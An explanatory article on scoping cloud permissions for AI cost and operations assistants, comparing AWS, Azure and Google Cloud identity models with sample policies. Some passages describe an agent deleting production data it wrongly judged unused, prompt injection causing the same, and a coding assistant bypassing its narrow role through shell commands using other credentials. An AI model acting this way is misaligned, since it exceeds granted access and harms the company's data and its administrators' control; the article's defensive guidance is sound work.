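# Least-privilege access for AI assistants that manage cloud costs and investigate infrastructure

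## What a cost assistant does and how cloud permissions work

Least-privilege access for AI cloud assistants means giving an assistant only the permissions its work requires. This has become a practical question because customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud now let AI systems read their bills, look for waste and trace a rise in spending to the change that caused it.

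Cloud providers charge by use, such as per hour of machine time or per gigabyte stored or moved. An engineer who can start a machine can therefore add to the bill, and the finance department may not find out until the end of the month. FinOps, a blend of "finance" and "DevOps", is the management of this spending. Its practitioners assign charges to the teams that incurred them, forecast costs, buy discounted commitments, look for unused machines, and explain sudden increases.

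A cost assistant is an AI system that answers cost questions, or investigates cost changes, by calling a cloud provider's interfaces. It can rarely explain a cost increase from the bill alone. A bill shows that one kind of use cost more on Tuesday than on Monday, but the cause is usually in another service, perhaps a network setting that someone changed. Giving the assistant access to more services improves its explanations but also exposes more of the company's systems.

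### The working loop

A language model reaches a cloud account only through the ordinary software around it. When a question or an alert arrives, the software passes it to the model with descriptions of the available tools, which are functions the software can run, such as one that fetches costs between two dates. The model replies with the name of a tool and the values to put into it. The software then sends the matching request to the provider's API (application programming interface, the channel through which programs give a cloud its instructions). The provider checks whether the identity behind the request has permission, and the software adds the data or refusal to the model's input. This repeats until the model gives an answer instead of choosing another tool.

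The cloud provider checks permissions outside the model. If the assistant lacks permission to access the payroll files, the provider refuses the request whatever the model produces, whereas the model may not follow an instruction in the prompt to leave those files alone.

AWS's *Announcing enhanced cost management capabilities in Amazon Q Developer* (2025) uses the example question "Why did costs for this application increase last week?" The assistant first retrieves costs and usage by service, account or resource. It then forms hypotheses, gathers data from several sources to test them, and calculates figures such as the effective cost of an hour of machine time. It also shows each API call and its parameters, with a link where the customer can check the number. Google Cloud says its assistant also uses tool calls and follows several hypotheses in parallel. In both designs, later calls depend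 on what earlier ones returned, and a call reads real data even if the hypothesis it tests is wrong.

### The assistants on offer

Amazon Q Developer is AWS's general assistant. Its cost chat answers questions from a panel in the AWS console, the website where customers manage their accounts. AWS added cost charts and resource tables to the panel in February 2026, according to its *Amazon announces generative AI-based artifacts in Amazon Q Developer for visualizing resource* (2026). AWS will end support for Q's code-editor plugins and paid subscriptions on 30 April 2027, but the console version is unaffected, according to AWS News' *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement* (2026).

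AWS FinOps Agent, which AWS (2026) released in preview on 9 June 2026, answers cost questions, produces scheduled reports and can start an investigation by itself when AWS's anomaly detector raises an alert. It posts its findings to Slack or to Jira, a ticketing system. TechTarget's *AWS launches FinOps agent, expands Bedrock cost tracking* (2026) reported that the agent does not make infrastructure changes or apply optimisations. AWS still labelled it a preview in September 2026.

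AWS DevOps Agent investigates outages and performance problems, including in applications that run on Azure or in a customer's own data centre. It became generally available on 31 March 2026 (AWS, 2026). Read-only actions are on by default and actions that create or modify resources are off, according to the product's change log, AWS's *What's new*. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*, a machine-written news alert about AWS's 2026 conference, describes a generally available "AWS Ops Agent" as the next evolution of DevOps Agent, with financial operations in preview. The alert does not connect that preview to FinOps Agent, so the future of the separate cost product is uncertain.

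Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's counterpart to DevOps Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services running). Microsoft says it queries logs and metrics, investigates incidents and can take actions on the user's behalf. *What's new in Azure SRE Agent in the GA release* (dchelupati, 2026) announced its general availability on 10 March 2026. According to Microsoft's *azure sre agent* news page, the agent received its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, at the Ignite conference later that year and began to investigate across AWS and Google Cloud.

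Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for its own cloud, monitors cost alerts and explains spikes by matching them with infrastructure changes. Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist* page listed it in September 2026 as a free preview, with charges to follow for some features.

The sixth product, AWS Labs' *AWS Billing and Cost Management MCP Server*, is a program that customers install themselves and connect to an assistant of their choice, such as a coding assistant on an engineer's laptop. It offers the assistant about three dozen cost tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call tools offered by other programs.

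The products also differ in whose permissions they use. The MCP server makes every call with the caller's own AWS credentials. This is a form of pass-through access, in which the assistant acts with the permissions of the person asking. For FinOps Agent, administrators configure each agent with its own scoped access, following the idea of an agent role, which is a role created for the assistant itself.

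### An example: the NAT gateway bill

A hypothetical company keeps its machines on a private network in AWS's Northern Virginia region. The machines have no public addresses, so their traffic to the outside passes through a network address translation (NAT) gateway, and AWS charges for every gigabyte the gateway processes. AWS's list price in that region is $0.045 per gigabyte, so the company's usual 100 GB a day costs $4.50. Then traffic jumps to 2,000 GB a day, which raises the daily charge to $90 and adds $2,565 over thirty days.

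The cause is a deleted network route. Every night, a scheduled job on one of the private machines copies a database to S3, AWS's file storage service. The copy used to travel through a gateway endpoint, a free private route from the company's network to S3, until an engineer deleted the endpoint while tidying up the network. The job kept working because it could still reach S3's public addresses through the NAT gateway. No error appeared in any log, so the first sign of trouble was the bill.

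To explain the charge, an investigator has to assemble facts from several services:

| Fact to find | Where AWS holds it |
|---|---|
| Which charge rose, in which account, from which day | Cost Explorer, the history of costs and usage |
| Which gateway carried the traffic, and at what hours | CloudWatch metrics, the measurements AWS takes of running resources |
| Which machine sent the traffic, and to which addresses | VPC Flow Logs, records of network connections, if the company has switched them on |
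| Which route the machine's traffic takes now | Route tables and endpoints, which belong to EC2, the compute service |
| Who deleted the endpoint, and when | CloudTrail, the log of calls to AWS's interfaces |
| What the machine does at that hour | The job's schedule, and its output in CloudWatch Logs |
| Which database the job copies, and how large it is | RDS, the managed database service |

AWS may have no record of who owns the export. Users can upload context files to FinOps Agent to fill such gaps, and InfoQ's *AWS Previews FinOps Agent for Cost Analysis and Optimization* gives tables that match accounts to owners as one example.

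An assistant would probably start with costs by service, where the rise appears under the vague heading "EC2-Other", and then break that heading down until it found the gateway's traffic charge. The extra traffic could have several causes. A new software release might be downloading far more data than before. An intruder might be copying out the company's files, since 1,900 extra gigabytes leaving every night would look much the same on the gateway's meter. Or a private route might be missing. The destination addresses in the flow logs would help confirm or rule out theft, the route tables would show whether the private route still exists, and a list of recent deployments would help confirm or rule out the software release. Nobody can tell from the original question which of these records the assistant will need to read.

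An assistant that can read fewer services gives a weaker answer. AWS names Cost Explorer, Cost Anomaly Detection, Cost Optimization Hub, Compute Optimizer and CloudTrail as FinOps Agent's integrations. Together these five record the size of the charge and the deletion of the endpoint, but not the route table or the flow logs. An agent limited to them has to infer that the deletion caused the charge from the timing and from the model's general knowledge of how AWS networks behave. That inference is right in the NAT case, but in a busy account, where engineers make hundreds of changes a day, timing is much weaker evidence. This makes it hard to accept in full AWS's claim, quoted by InfoQ, that the agent "identifies the change that drove the spike".

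### Principals, roles and policies

Every request to a cloud comes from an identity, which AWS calls the principal. The principal can be a user, a role or a service. A role is an identity with its own permissions that a person or service takes on temporarily. Each role has a trust policy that specifies who may take it on.

The permissions themselves stand in policies. A policy is a document that states which actions a principal may perform, on which resources and under which conditions. An action is a single kind of operation, such as listing route tables. A resource is the thing acted on, such as one storage bucket. A condition is a further test that the request must pass, for example that it concerns a particular region. This short AWS policy, written for the NAT example, uses all of them:

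```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["ec2:DescribeRouteTables", "ec2:DescribeVpcEndpoints"],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"aws:RequestedRegion": "us-east-1"}}
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-nightly-export/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement lets the principal list route tables and endpoints in Northern Virginia (`us-east-1`). The second forbids it from opening any file in the bucket that receives the database copy.

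AWS denies access by default. When a request comes in, AWS first checks the applicable policies for a statement that denies it. If one matches, the request fails. Otherwise, AWS looks for a statement that allows the request, and the request fails if there is none. Suppose the assistant holds only the policy above. A request for the route tables in Northern Virginia succeeds. The same request for Ireland, which no statement mentions, fails because nothing allows it. Suppose a colleague then attaches a second policy to the same role that allows it to read every file in S3. The assistant can now open files in the company's other buckets, but it still can't open the nightly export, because the first policy explicitly denies access to it and an explicit deny overrides any allow.

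Azure and Google Cloud work from the same ideas under other names.

| AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Security principal (user, group, service principal or managed identity) | Principal (user, group or service account) |
| Role, as an identity for software | Managed identity or service principal | Service account |
| Policy | Role definition plus role assignment | Allow policy, which ties principals to roles |
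| Action, e.g. `ec2:DescribeRouteTables` | Action, e.g. `Microsoft.Network/routeTables/read` | Permission, e.g. `compute.routes.list` |
| Resource | Scope: management group, subscription, resource group or single resource | Organisation, folder, project or single resource |
| Condition | Condition on a role assignment, for some actions only | IAM condition |
| Explicit deny | Deny assignment | Deny policy |

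The word "role" causes the most confusion. In AWS, a role is an identity that someone can assume, whereas in Azure and Google Cloud it is a named set of permissions that an administrator grants to an identity. In Azure and Google Cloud, a role granted on a subscription or project also applies to everything inside it. If an administrator grants an assistant "Reader" on an Azure subscription, the assistant has that role on every resource group in the subscription, including any created later.

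### Least privilege and calls chosen at run time

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the principle of least privilege its standard form in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where they wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage a program can do when it goes wrong. They added that if someone later suspects misuse of a privilege, there are fewer programs to examine. They also recommended basing access on permission rather than exclusion, as cloud providers now do when they deny access by default.

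Applying the definition requires knowing what the job needs. That is easy for the nightly export, which reads one database and writes to one bucket every night. The engineer who wrote it can list the permissions it needs from the code. If one is missing, the job fails on its first night and the engineer adds it.

A cost assistant has no such code to read. Suppose an administrator writes its policy in January, and somebody asks about a NAT gateway in March. The model picks its calls based on results that did not exist in January, and it may pick different ones if a colleague asks the same question an hour later. The administrator therefore can't know exactly which privileges an investigation needs until it is over.

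The set of permissions an assistant can use is limited, because the assistant can call only the tools that its software offers. A publisher can list the permissions behind those tools, and AWS Labs lists 54 actions for the billing MCP server. Twenty-one of them serve a storage-analysis feature that is irrelevant to the NAT gateway question, and many of the others concern discount purchases or oversized machines. None of the server's tools looks up a route table, a flow log or the record of who deleted the endpoint. An administrator who grants the whole list therefore allows dozens of actions that this investigation never uses, and the assistant still cannot find the cause.

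A narrow grant also has drawbacks. When the provider refuses a call, a well-built assistant reports the missing permission, and a person decides whether to grant it. A worse one answers from the data it could reach, and the reader may not notice that some of the evidence is missing. InfoQ quotes a practitioner who complained that agents running autonomously within guardrails learn where the guardrails are only by hitting them. Administrators have much the same problem, because they learn which permissions a policy lacks only after the provider refuses a call during an investigation. Audit logs of past investigations help administrators predict which permissions the assistant will need, but they cover only the questions that people have already asked.

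An administrator can decide in advance what kind of question the assistant should answer. "Explain changes in network charges in these four accounts" is a job in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, and a person who knows AWS can write down in an afternoon which services it involves. "Help with costs" is too vague for that, and a policy written for it will tend to allow the assistant to read everything.

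## Whose permissions the assistant uses

A policy takes effect only when an administrator attaches it to a principal, and a cost assistant can access the cloud as any of several principals. It may use the permissions of the person asking, a role of its own, or whatever credentials are stored on the machine where it runs.

In the NAT gateway case, an engineer asks why network charges rose this week. The assistant's first call is probably `ce:GetCostAndUsage`, the Cost Explorer action that returns charges by date and service. The product the engineer used determines which principal's permissions AWS checks.

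### Pass-through access in Amazon Q

Suppose she asks in the Amazon Q panel of the AWS console, signed in under her own role. According to AWS's *Security for cost management capabilities in Amazon Q Developer*, that role needs permission to chat with Q, permission to use the services that hold the cost data, and `q:PassRequest`, which lets Q call any AWS API that her role may call. When the model picks the cost tool, Q sends `ce:GetCostAndUsage` with her permissions, and AWS evaluates her policies as if she had opened Cost Explorer herself, so Q can't access Cost Explorer if she can't.

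An administrator who adds `q:PassRequest` so that Q can read the bill also authorises Q to stop machines or delete files, wherever the user's own role allows it. AWS's *User permissions* gives one sample policy for cost questions and another for letting Q perform actions in the account, and both contain the same seven Q permissions. In practice Q can do only what its tools support, but AWS can add tools without any change to the customer's policies.

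The condition key `aws:CalledVia` lets an administrator treat Q's calls differently from the user's own. When one AWS service makes a request on a principal's behalf, this key holds the names of the services in between. AWS's example policy allows the user to chat with Q, allows every Cost Explorer action, and then adds this denial:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "ce:*",
  "Resource": "*",
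  "Condition": {
    "ForAnyValue:StringEquals": {"aws:CalledVia": "q.amazonaws.com"}
  }
}
```

If the engineer opens Cost Explorer herself, her request carries no `aws:CalledVia` value, so the condition fails and the denial doesn't apply. Her general Cost Explorer permission then lets her see the figures. If she asks Q for the same figures, the key contains `q.amazonaws.com`, so the condition is met and the explicit deny overrides the allow. The key can hold several names because Q might call a second service that then calls a third. `ForAnyValue` applies the denial if Q appears anywhere in that chain.

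A company that uses Q for cost answers will not want this exact policy, since it blocks them. The administrator can instead replace `"Action": "ce:*"` with `"NotAction": "ce:Get*"`, so that the statement denies Q everything except Cost Explorer's read calls. The engineer keeps all her usual access, so she could still restart a machine, but Q could not do it for her. The `NotAction` list would need a few more entries if Q should also look up prices or savings recommendations.

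Such rules are safer written as denials. AWS's page also has a version built from allow statements, which is meant to let Q list EC2 machines and let the user do anything in EC2 directly. The statement for the user's direct calls uses a `ForAnyValue` test that `aws:CalledVia` is something other than Q. Direct calls have no value for that key, and AWS treats a `ForAnyValue` test on a missing key as false, so the statement may not allow those calls. Administrators should test this version before relying on it.

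A blunter control is to deny `q:PassRequest`, which leaves a chat panel that answers general questions but can't look anything up in the account. AWS also shows how to confine Q to particular regions, but Cost Explorer keeps its data in Northern Virginia, so a company that confined Q to Ireland would probably lose its cost answers.

### The agent role in AWS FinOps Agent

If the engineer asks FinOps Agent the same question, it doesn't use her own Cost Explorer permissions. She opens the agent's web application from the AWS console, which requires her role to have permission to find the agent and start a login session. When she sends her message, the FinOps Agent service assumes an operator role, which has permission to create conversations, tasks and reports. To fetch the figures, the service uses a separate agent role to call `ce:GetCostAndUsage`. AWS's *Monitoring and observability* confirms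 that the web application's actions run under the operator role, which all its users share, and that calls to other AWS services run under the agent role.

The guide from AWS (2026) gives the two roles different policies. The operator role can manage the agent's chats and documents and accept its pending requests for the human user, but it cannot read the bill. The agent role can read billing and infrastructure data but cannot accept those requests, so the credentials used to gather evidence cannot also be used to approve what the agent proposes.

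An agent role also lets the assistant work when nobody is signed in. If AWS detects an unusual charge at three in the morning, there is no signed-in user whose permissions FinOps Agent could use.

Both roles use the same trust policy. AWS publishes a sample for administrators who create the roles themselves, and it has a single statement that allows the following:

| Part of the trust policy | What it does |
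|---|---|
| `Principal`: `finops-agent.amazonaws.com` | Lets the FinOps Agent service take on the role. The engineer can't take it on herself. |
| `Action`: `sts:AssumeRole` | Lets the service obtain temporary credentials for the role. |
| `Action`: `sts:SetSourceIdentity` | Lets the service label the session with a source identity, which names the user it is working for in the logs. |
| `Condition`: `aws:SourceAccount` equals the company's account number | Requires the service to be working for an agent in the company's own account. |
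| `Condition`: `aws:SourceArn` matches `arn:aws:finops-agent:*:` + account number + `:agentspace/*` | Requires the service to be working for a FinOps agent in that account. The first asterisk accepts any region and the last accepts any agent. |

An ARN, or Amazon Resource Name, is the full identifier of something in AWS, and "agent space" is the API's name for an agent.

The two conditions guard against the confused deputy problem, in which a program doesn't check whom it is working for and so uses its authority for someone who lacks it. FinOps Agent serves many AWS customers under one service name. Suppose a stranger creates an agent in his own AWS account and enters the ARN of the company's role as the role to use. The `Principal` line would allow the request, because the company's role trusts the service and the request comes from the service. The stranger could then ask his agent about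 the company's bill. With the conditions, AWS compares the stranger's account number with the company's and refuses the request. The service might well reject the stranger's setup earlier, but the conditions protect the role even if it doesn't. AWS uses the same two keys for DevOps Agent's investigation role and labels them confused-deputy protection.

The last asterisk in the sample is more of a problem inside the company. Suppose the finance department has an agent whose role can read the whole organisation's costs, and a product team has an agent with a narrower role. The asterisk lets either agent use the finance role. AWS's sample policy for administrators makes this easy to exploit, because it lets them pass FinOps Agent any role in the account that trusts the service. A product team's administrator could create a new agent, choose the finance role, and ask about the whole organisation's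 costs.

Replacing the asterisk with the finance agent's ID prevents this. By default, AWS's creation wizard writes a trust policy for the new agent alone. Administrators who write their own roles have to use the asterisk at first, because the agent has no ID until it exists. They then have to narrow the policy later, which is easy to forget because the agent works without that step.

Even a trust policy that names one agent does not identify the person talking to it. AWS checks that the finance agent is using the finance role, and the service then uses that role on behalf of anyone who can open the chat.

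### Credentials on an engineer's laptop

The engineer might instead type her question into a coding assistant on her laptop, which runs the billing MCP server from AWS Labs. The server's configuration can specify an AWS profile, which is a named set of credentials on the laptop. Otherwise, the server uses the profile named "default". AWS checks the `ce:GetCostAndUsage` call against the permissions of the principal those credentials belong to.

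That principal often has more permissions than the job needs. AWS warns on its security blog that developers often give their agents administrator credentials, shared development roles or even production roles. Companies give people such broad roles because they assume a person will recognise a production database and think before deleting it. An agent can make thousands of calls in seconds without that check. Separate AWS guidance on managing agents' identities places sharing roles between agents and people at its lowest maturity level.

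The blog recommends a narrower role for agents, which the developer names in the MCP server's configuration. This limits the MCP server, but it may not limit the assistant. Coding assistants can usually run shell commands, so the model can bypass the role by calling AWS through the command-line tool with any other credentials on the laptop, including the engineer's administrator profile if it is still there. The role does limit access when the assistant runs somewhere with no other credentials, such as a dedicated container.

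AWS does offer a way to tell agents' calls from people's, but only for the MCP servers that it hosts itself. AWS launched four of these in preview in late 2025. The general-purpose one can call more than 15,000 AWS API operations with the user's existing permissions. Whenever one of these servers passes on a request, AWS attaches two condition keys:

- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true for any request that came through a hosted server.
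- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` holds the name of the particular server, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`.

AWS adds the keys itself, so callers can't forge them. A company can therefore let an engineer delete S3 files but deny the same deletion when `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true.

Small mistakes in these policies can lock people out. AWS's post on the new keys includes an example that is meant to make agents manage Kubernetes clusters through one particular server. It denies cluster operations whenever `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` does not equal that server's name. The key is missing when a person makes the call directly, and AWS treats "does not equal" as true for a missing key, so the policy would deny that call too. The later AWS post fixes the example by adding a test that `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true.

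Customers could once block the hosted server by denying actions such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`. AWS now warns that these actions have no effect in a policy, so a company that still relies on such a denial is no longer blocking the server. It needs a new denial based on the condition keys.

The billing MCP server gets neither key, because customers run it themselves. They can modify it to assume a role with session tags, which are labels attached to a temporary session, and then write policies that test for a tag such as `AccessType` = `AI`. The server's code supplies the tag, so customers have to trust that nobody has altered that code. With either method, a shell command sent directly to AWS carries neither a key nor a tag, and AWS treats it as the engineer's own.

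### Azure SRE Agent and Gemini Cloud Assist

Microsoft combines an agent role with a pass-through fallback. *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains that every agent comes with a managed identity, which is a software identity whose credentials Azure manages, so the customer has no password to store. An administrator chooses which resource groups the agent covers, and Azure gives the identity roles on them. If the administrator chooses none, the identity has no permissions.

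Before each action, the agent checks whether its managed identity has the necessary role. If it does, the agent acts under that identity, whoever made the request. If not, it asks to use a person's permissions temporarily, which Microsoft calls on-behalf-of access. Suppose the company runs on Azure and has given its agent access to the resource group with its machines but not the one with its network. The agent can't read the route table, so it asks for authorisation. The engineer can't grant this, because it requires a user with the SRE Agent Administrator role and a work or school account. Once an administrator agrees, the agent performs the operation with the administrator's permissions and then returns to its own identity.

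Microsoft's examples of the fallback all involve changes, such as restarting a service, but it says the same flow covers everything the agent does, including scheduled and autonomous work. Only administrators can lend the agent their permissions, so an ordinary user can't widen its access during a chat. But administrators are likely to have broad permissions, so an agent that needs to read one route table may borrow an identity that can delete the whole network.

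In chat, Gemini Cloud Assist has the same permissions as the user querying it, according to Google Cloud's *IAM requirements for using Gemini Cloud Assist*. When it works in the background, for instance on a cost anomaly, it instead uses a dedicated agent identity that belongs to the project. By default, this identity can only read telemetry and logs, and an administrator must grant any further access, such as to databases or storage buckets.

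The same cost spike can therefore produce different answers depending on how the investigation starts. If the engineer asks about the spike in chat, the investigation can use only the data she can read, but if Cloud Assist detects it first, the investigation can use everything the agent identity can read. Google's Viewer role for Cloud Assist lets people open investigations and reports without letting them chat with the agent, so some of them may read findings based on data they couldn't query themselves. A company that restricts access to data also needs to restrict access to reports based on it.

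### An administrator and an employee without billing access

The differences matter most when the person asking has far more access than the question requires, or too little. The table shows what happens when an administrator with full access to the account and an employee who is not allowed to see cost data ask the same cost question.

| Assistant | The administrator asks | The employee asks |
|---|---|---|
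| Amazon Q | Q may call anything the administrator may call | AWS refuses the call |
| FinOps Agent | The agent role's policy applies | AWS returns the figures |
| MCP server on a laptop | The assistant often has the administrator's full access | AWS refuses, unless the laptop holds a more powerful shared role |
| Azure SRE Agent | The managed identity applies, plus the administrator's permissions if he lends them | The managed identity applies |
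| Gemini Cloud Assist in chat | The assistant has the administrator's full access | Google Cloud refuses the call |

Pass-through access gives Q more access than it needs when the user is the administrator. His question needs perhaps half a dozen read calls, but Q is allowed to make any call he could. Usually this does no harm, because the model fetches the charges and stops. But in its blog post, AWS advises customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. In one of the post's hypothetical cases, an agent analysing storage charges wrongly concludes that production data is unused and deletes it to save money. Hidden instructions in the data (prompt injection) could lead to the same result. A read-only agent role would make that deletion impossible, however senior the user.

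With the shared agent role, the employee can get cost data that his own permissions don't let him see. AWS's sample policy for FinOps Agent users includes Cost Explorer permissions, but AWS says these are optional and let users check the agent's findings. If the company removes them, the employee can no longer open Cost Explorer or use it to check the agent's figures, but he can still get last month's costs by account by asking the agent.

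AWS clearly intends this, and many companies will be happy with it. Employees often lack Cost Explorer access only because nobody thought they needed it, and a chat window that explains their team's bill is a convenient way to provide it. But if the company withheld access on purpose, perhaps because the bill reveals negotiated discounts or spending on an unannounced project, the agent undoes that decision for everyone who can open it. This is another confused deputy problem, except that the person without authority now works for the company, so the request meets every condition in the trust policy.

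A user of Gemini Enterprise, a separate Google assistant for searching company data, seems to have had the same problem. In the forum thread *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*, a test user could access a database table through the assistant without having permission to access it himself. One respondent explained that the assistant fetched the data with its own service account, so the user's restrictions never applied, and suggested restricting that account or giving the assistant a filtered view of the table. A forum thread is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the explanation matches how shared agent roles work.

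### Separate agents and short-lived roles

A shared agent role is safe only if it can read no more than its least trusted user is allowed to see. A single company-wide agent with such a limited role could not explain much, so a company with sensitive billing data needs several agents. FinOps Agent supports multiple agents, and AWS says they share no permissions or data. The company can let its finance agent read the whole bill and give each product team's agent a narrower role.

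Separate agents keep the teams apart only if each role's trust policy names its own agent in place of the asterisk and the company controls who can open which agent. AWS's sample policy for web users applies to every agent in the account, so a product engineer who holds it could open the finance agent. The administrator can try to narrow the policy to one agent, and should test that the restriction works. Placing the finance agent in a separate AWS account is a firmer barrier, because users reach an agent through the console of the account that contains it. Either way, the company has more roles to maintain, and a product team's agent won't be able to explain a charge that began in another team's systems.

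Short-lived roles help most with pass-through access. An administrator can switch to a read-only cost role before opening Q. Since `q:PassRequest` gives Q the permissions of the user's current role, Q can then read costs and nothing else. Switching takes a few seconds, but the administrator has to remember to do it. A denial based on `aws:CalledVia` is better for people who hold powerful roles all day, because it applies every time.

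Companies that build their own assistants can fix both failures at once. Their software can take on the agent role separately for each question and attach a session policy, an extra policy that applies only to that temporary session. As AWS explains, the session then has only the permissions that both the role and the session policy allow. The software could leave Cost Explorer out of the session policy when the person asking has no access to it. The administrator's session would still have no more than the agent role allows, and the employee's session could not read the bill. But the software must correctly determine what each user may see every time, and a mistake brings back the original problem. FinOps Agent's customers don't have this option, because AWS's service takes on the role and they control only the role itself.

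An expiry time mainly limits the harm from stolen or forgotten tokens. Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT can connect to AWS's hosted MCP server through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise an application without giving it a password. AWS says that this gives the agent no permissions beyond the user's own, and that each access token lasts for up to an hour. If the user withdraws the authorisation, the assistant can't obtain new tokens, but the current one keeps working until it expires. To cut the assistant off at once, an administrator has to use another condition key, `aws:SignInSessionArn`, to deny requests from that sign-in session. An agent can read or delete a great deal in an hour, so the role still needs a narrow policy.

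## What read-only access still exposes

Administrators often begin by making an assistant's role read-only. This stops the assistant from deleting the company's files, but it may still be able to open them.

A configuration read is a call that returns a resource's settings or metrics. A content read returns the data the resource holds, such as log lines, files or table rows. In the NAT gateway example, the nightly job copies a database to an S3 bucket. `s3:GetBucketLocation` returns the bucket's region, while `s3:GetObject` returns the database copy. Both names begin with "Get", and AWS classes both as "Read", so an administrator can't tell from the label which one returns customer data.

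### Secrets in settings

The two kinds of read overlap when people keep passwords or code in a resource's settings. For instance, EC2 machines can have a start-up script, which AWS calls user data. Engineers use it to install software, and some put a database password in it so the software can connect. `ec2:DescribeInstances` doesn't return the script, but `ec2:DescribeInstanceAttribute` does if the caller asks for it.

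Suppose the assistant needs to look up a route table, and an administrator allows `ec2:Describe*` instead of `ec2:DescribeRouteTables`. The assistant can see that the private route to S3 is missing, but it can also read the script that set up the export job, including any database password the engineer left in it. AWS uses the same wildcard in a sample policy for DevOps Agent, although the page also recommends listing individual actions.

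Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs called functions, has a similar problem. A function takes many of its settings from environment variables, which often include passwords and API keys. `lambda:GetFunction` returns these variables along with a temporary link to download the function's code. `lambda:ListFunctions` returns the environment variables of every function in the region, as well as the functions' names. If a company encrypts the variables with its own key, AWS shows the values only to callers who also have permission to use that key.

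AWS recommends giving DevOps Agent only read-only permissions. Its first sample policy allows `lambda:GetFunction` and two calls that return log lines, all on every resource. Another sample limits `lambda:GetFunction` to functions whose names begin with `production-`, but those functions are likely to hold the most valuable passwords.

`ssm:GetParameter` returns a value from Parameter Store, where companies keep software settings such as machine sizes and passwords. AWS can encrypt a parameter, but if the company uses the default key, AWS decrypts the value for anyone in the account whose policy allows the call. If the company uses its own key, the caller also needs permission to decrypt. AWS's *AmazonSSMReadOnlyAccess* (2015) allows every `ssm:Get` action on every resource, so a role with this policy can read all the passwords stored under the default key.

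### FinOps Agent's access to logs

Searching logs in CloudWatch takes two calls. `logs:StartQuery` specifies the log groups (collections of logs, usually from one source), the time range and the search itself, and returns an ID. The caller then passes the ID to `logs:GetQueryResults`, which returns the matching lines. Log lines are content, and developers don't always control what ends up in them. A developer chasing a bug may log whole customer requests and forget to turn this off afterwards.

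The policy that AWS documents for FinOps Agent's agent role allows both calls on every resource, so the role can search the text of any log group in the account, in any region. If the company uses that account to monitor other accounts through CloudWatch, the role may be able to search their logs too.

AWS's guide explains that the agent needs CloudTrail to find the change behind a cost spike, but it gives no reason for the log queries. One plausible reason is that a company can store VPC Flow Logs in CloudWatch, and these would show which machine sent the NAT gateway traffic. But the policy doesn't include `ec2:DescribeRouteTables`, so the role can't look up the missing route, even though it can search every application's logs.

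The policy also leaves out `logs:DescribeLogGroups`, the call that lists log groups. A caller normally needs a group's name to search it, but the omission does little to prevent searches because Lambda by default names each log group after its function, and the policy allows `lambda:ListFunctions`. That permission also exposes the functions' environment variables. FinOps Agent's software may discard them before they reach the model, but the role's policy doesn't require it to.

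By default, FinOps Agent's creation wizard attaches a managed policy, which AWS writes and updates and customers can't edit. The policy's main statement grew from 73 actions in the version AWS published on 3 June to 132 in the version last edited on 2 October 2026 (AWS, *FinOpsAgentAgentPolicy*, 2026), mostly through additions for billing, invoices and discounts. Both log actions still apply to every resource.

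AWS says customers can remove actions they don't need, so a company that writes its own policy can drop the log queries or restrict them to one log group. A company that prefers the managed policy can attach a second policy to the role with a denial such as this:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "logs:StartQuery",
  "NotResource": "arn:aws:logs:us-east-1:111122223333:log-group:example-flow-logs:*"
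}
```

`NotResource` makes the denial apply to everything except the flow logs, so the agent can search only those. `logs:GetQueryResults` needs no matching rule because it returns nothing without the ID of an existing query.

### General read-only roles compared

FinOps Agent's policy is at least written for one product. Companies that build their own assistant or connect one to an MCP server may instead use a general read-only role, which every provider offers.

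*ReadOnlyAccess* (2015) is the broadest of AWS's read-only policies. The May 2026 version has well over a thousand entries, many with wildcards. An assistant with this policy can read files with `s3:Get*`, copy whole database tables with `dynamodb:Scan`, download source code with `codecommit:GitPull`, and retrieve patient records from AWS's medical data store with `healthlake:ReadResource`. The policy also allows `aidevops:ListChats` and `aidevops:ListJournalRecords`, so a cost assistant could read what DevOps Agent found in its investigations.

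The policy omits the call that returns passwords from Secrets Manager, AWS's dedicated service for storing them. But it includes `ssm:Get*`, so the assistant can read passwords that the company keeps in Parameter Store encrypted with the default key.

nOps, which sells a cost-management tool, uses ReadOnlyAccess for its customers' accounts but adds a list of explicit denials, because the policy includes some access to sensitive data. This is better than using the policy alone, but somebody has to update the list whenever AWS adds another content read. ReadOnlyAccess is also incomplete. AWS re:Post's *How do I resolve "Access Denied" errors with the ReadOnlyAccess policy* explains that it lacks some services' read actions and tells administrators to add the missing ones in a policy of their own.

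The same page suggests ViewOnlyAccess for listing and describing resources without reading their data. This is a much better starting point for a cost assistant, but the description doesn't make clear whether the policy exposes secrets stored in resource settings. Before using it, an administrator should check whether the current version allows `ec2:DescribeInstanceAttribute` or `lambda:ListFunctions`.

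| Can the role return... | AWS ReadOnlyAccess | AWS ViewOnlyAccess | Azure Reader | Google Cloud Viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files in storage | Yes | No | No | Usually, through default bucket settings |
| Log lines | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, except restricted audit logs |
| Machines' start-up scripts | Yes | Check the policy | Yes, if stored as "user data" | Yes |
| Functions' environment variables | Yes, unless the company's own key protects them | Check the policy | No | Yes |
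| Passwords in the provider's dedicated secret store | No | No | No | No |

Azure comes closest to building the distinction into its permission system. It separates "actions" on resources from "data actions" on the data they hold. The Reader role includes every read action and no data actions, so an assistant with only that role can't open a file in a storage account. But Azure treats reading a resource's logs as an ordinary action, so the assistant can still read log lines.

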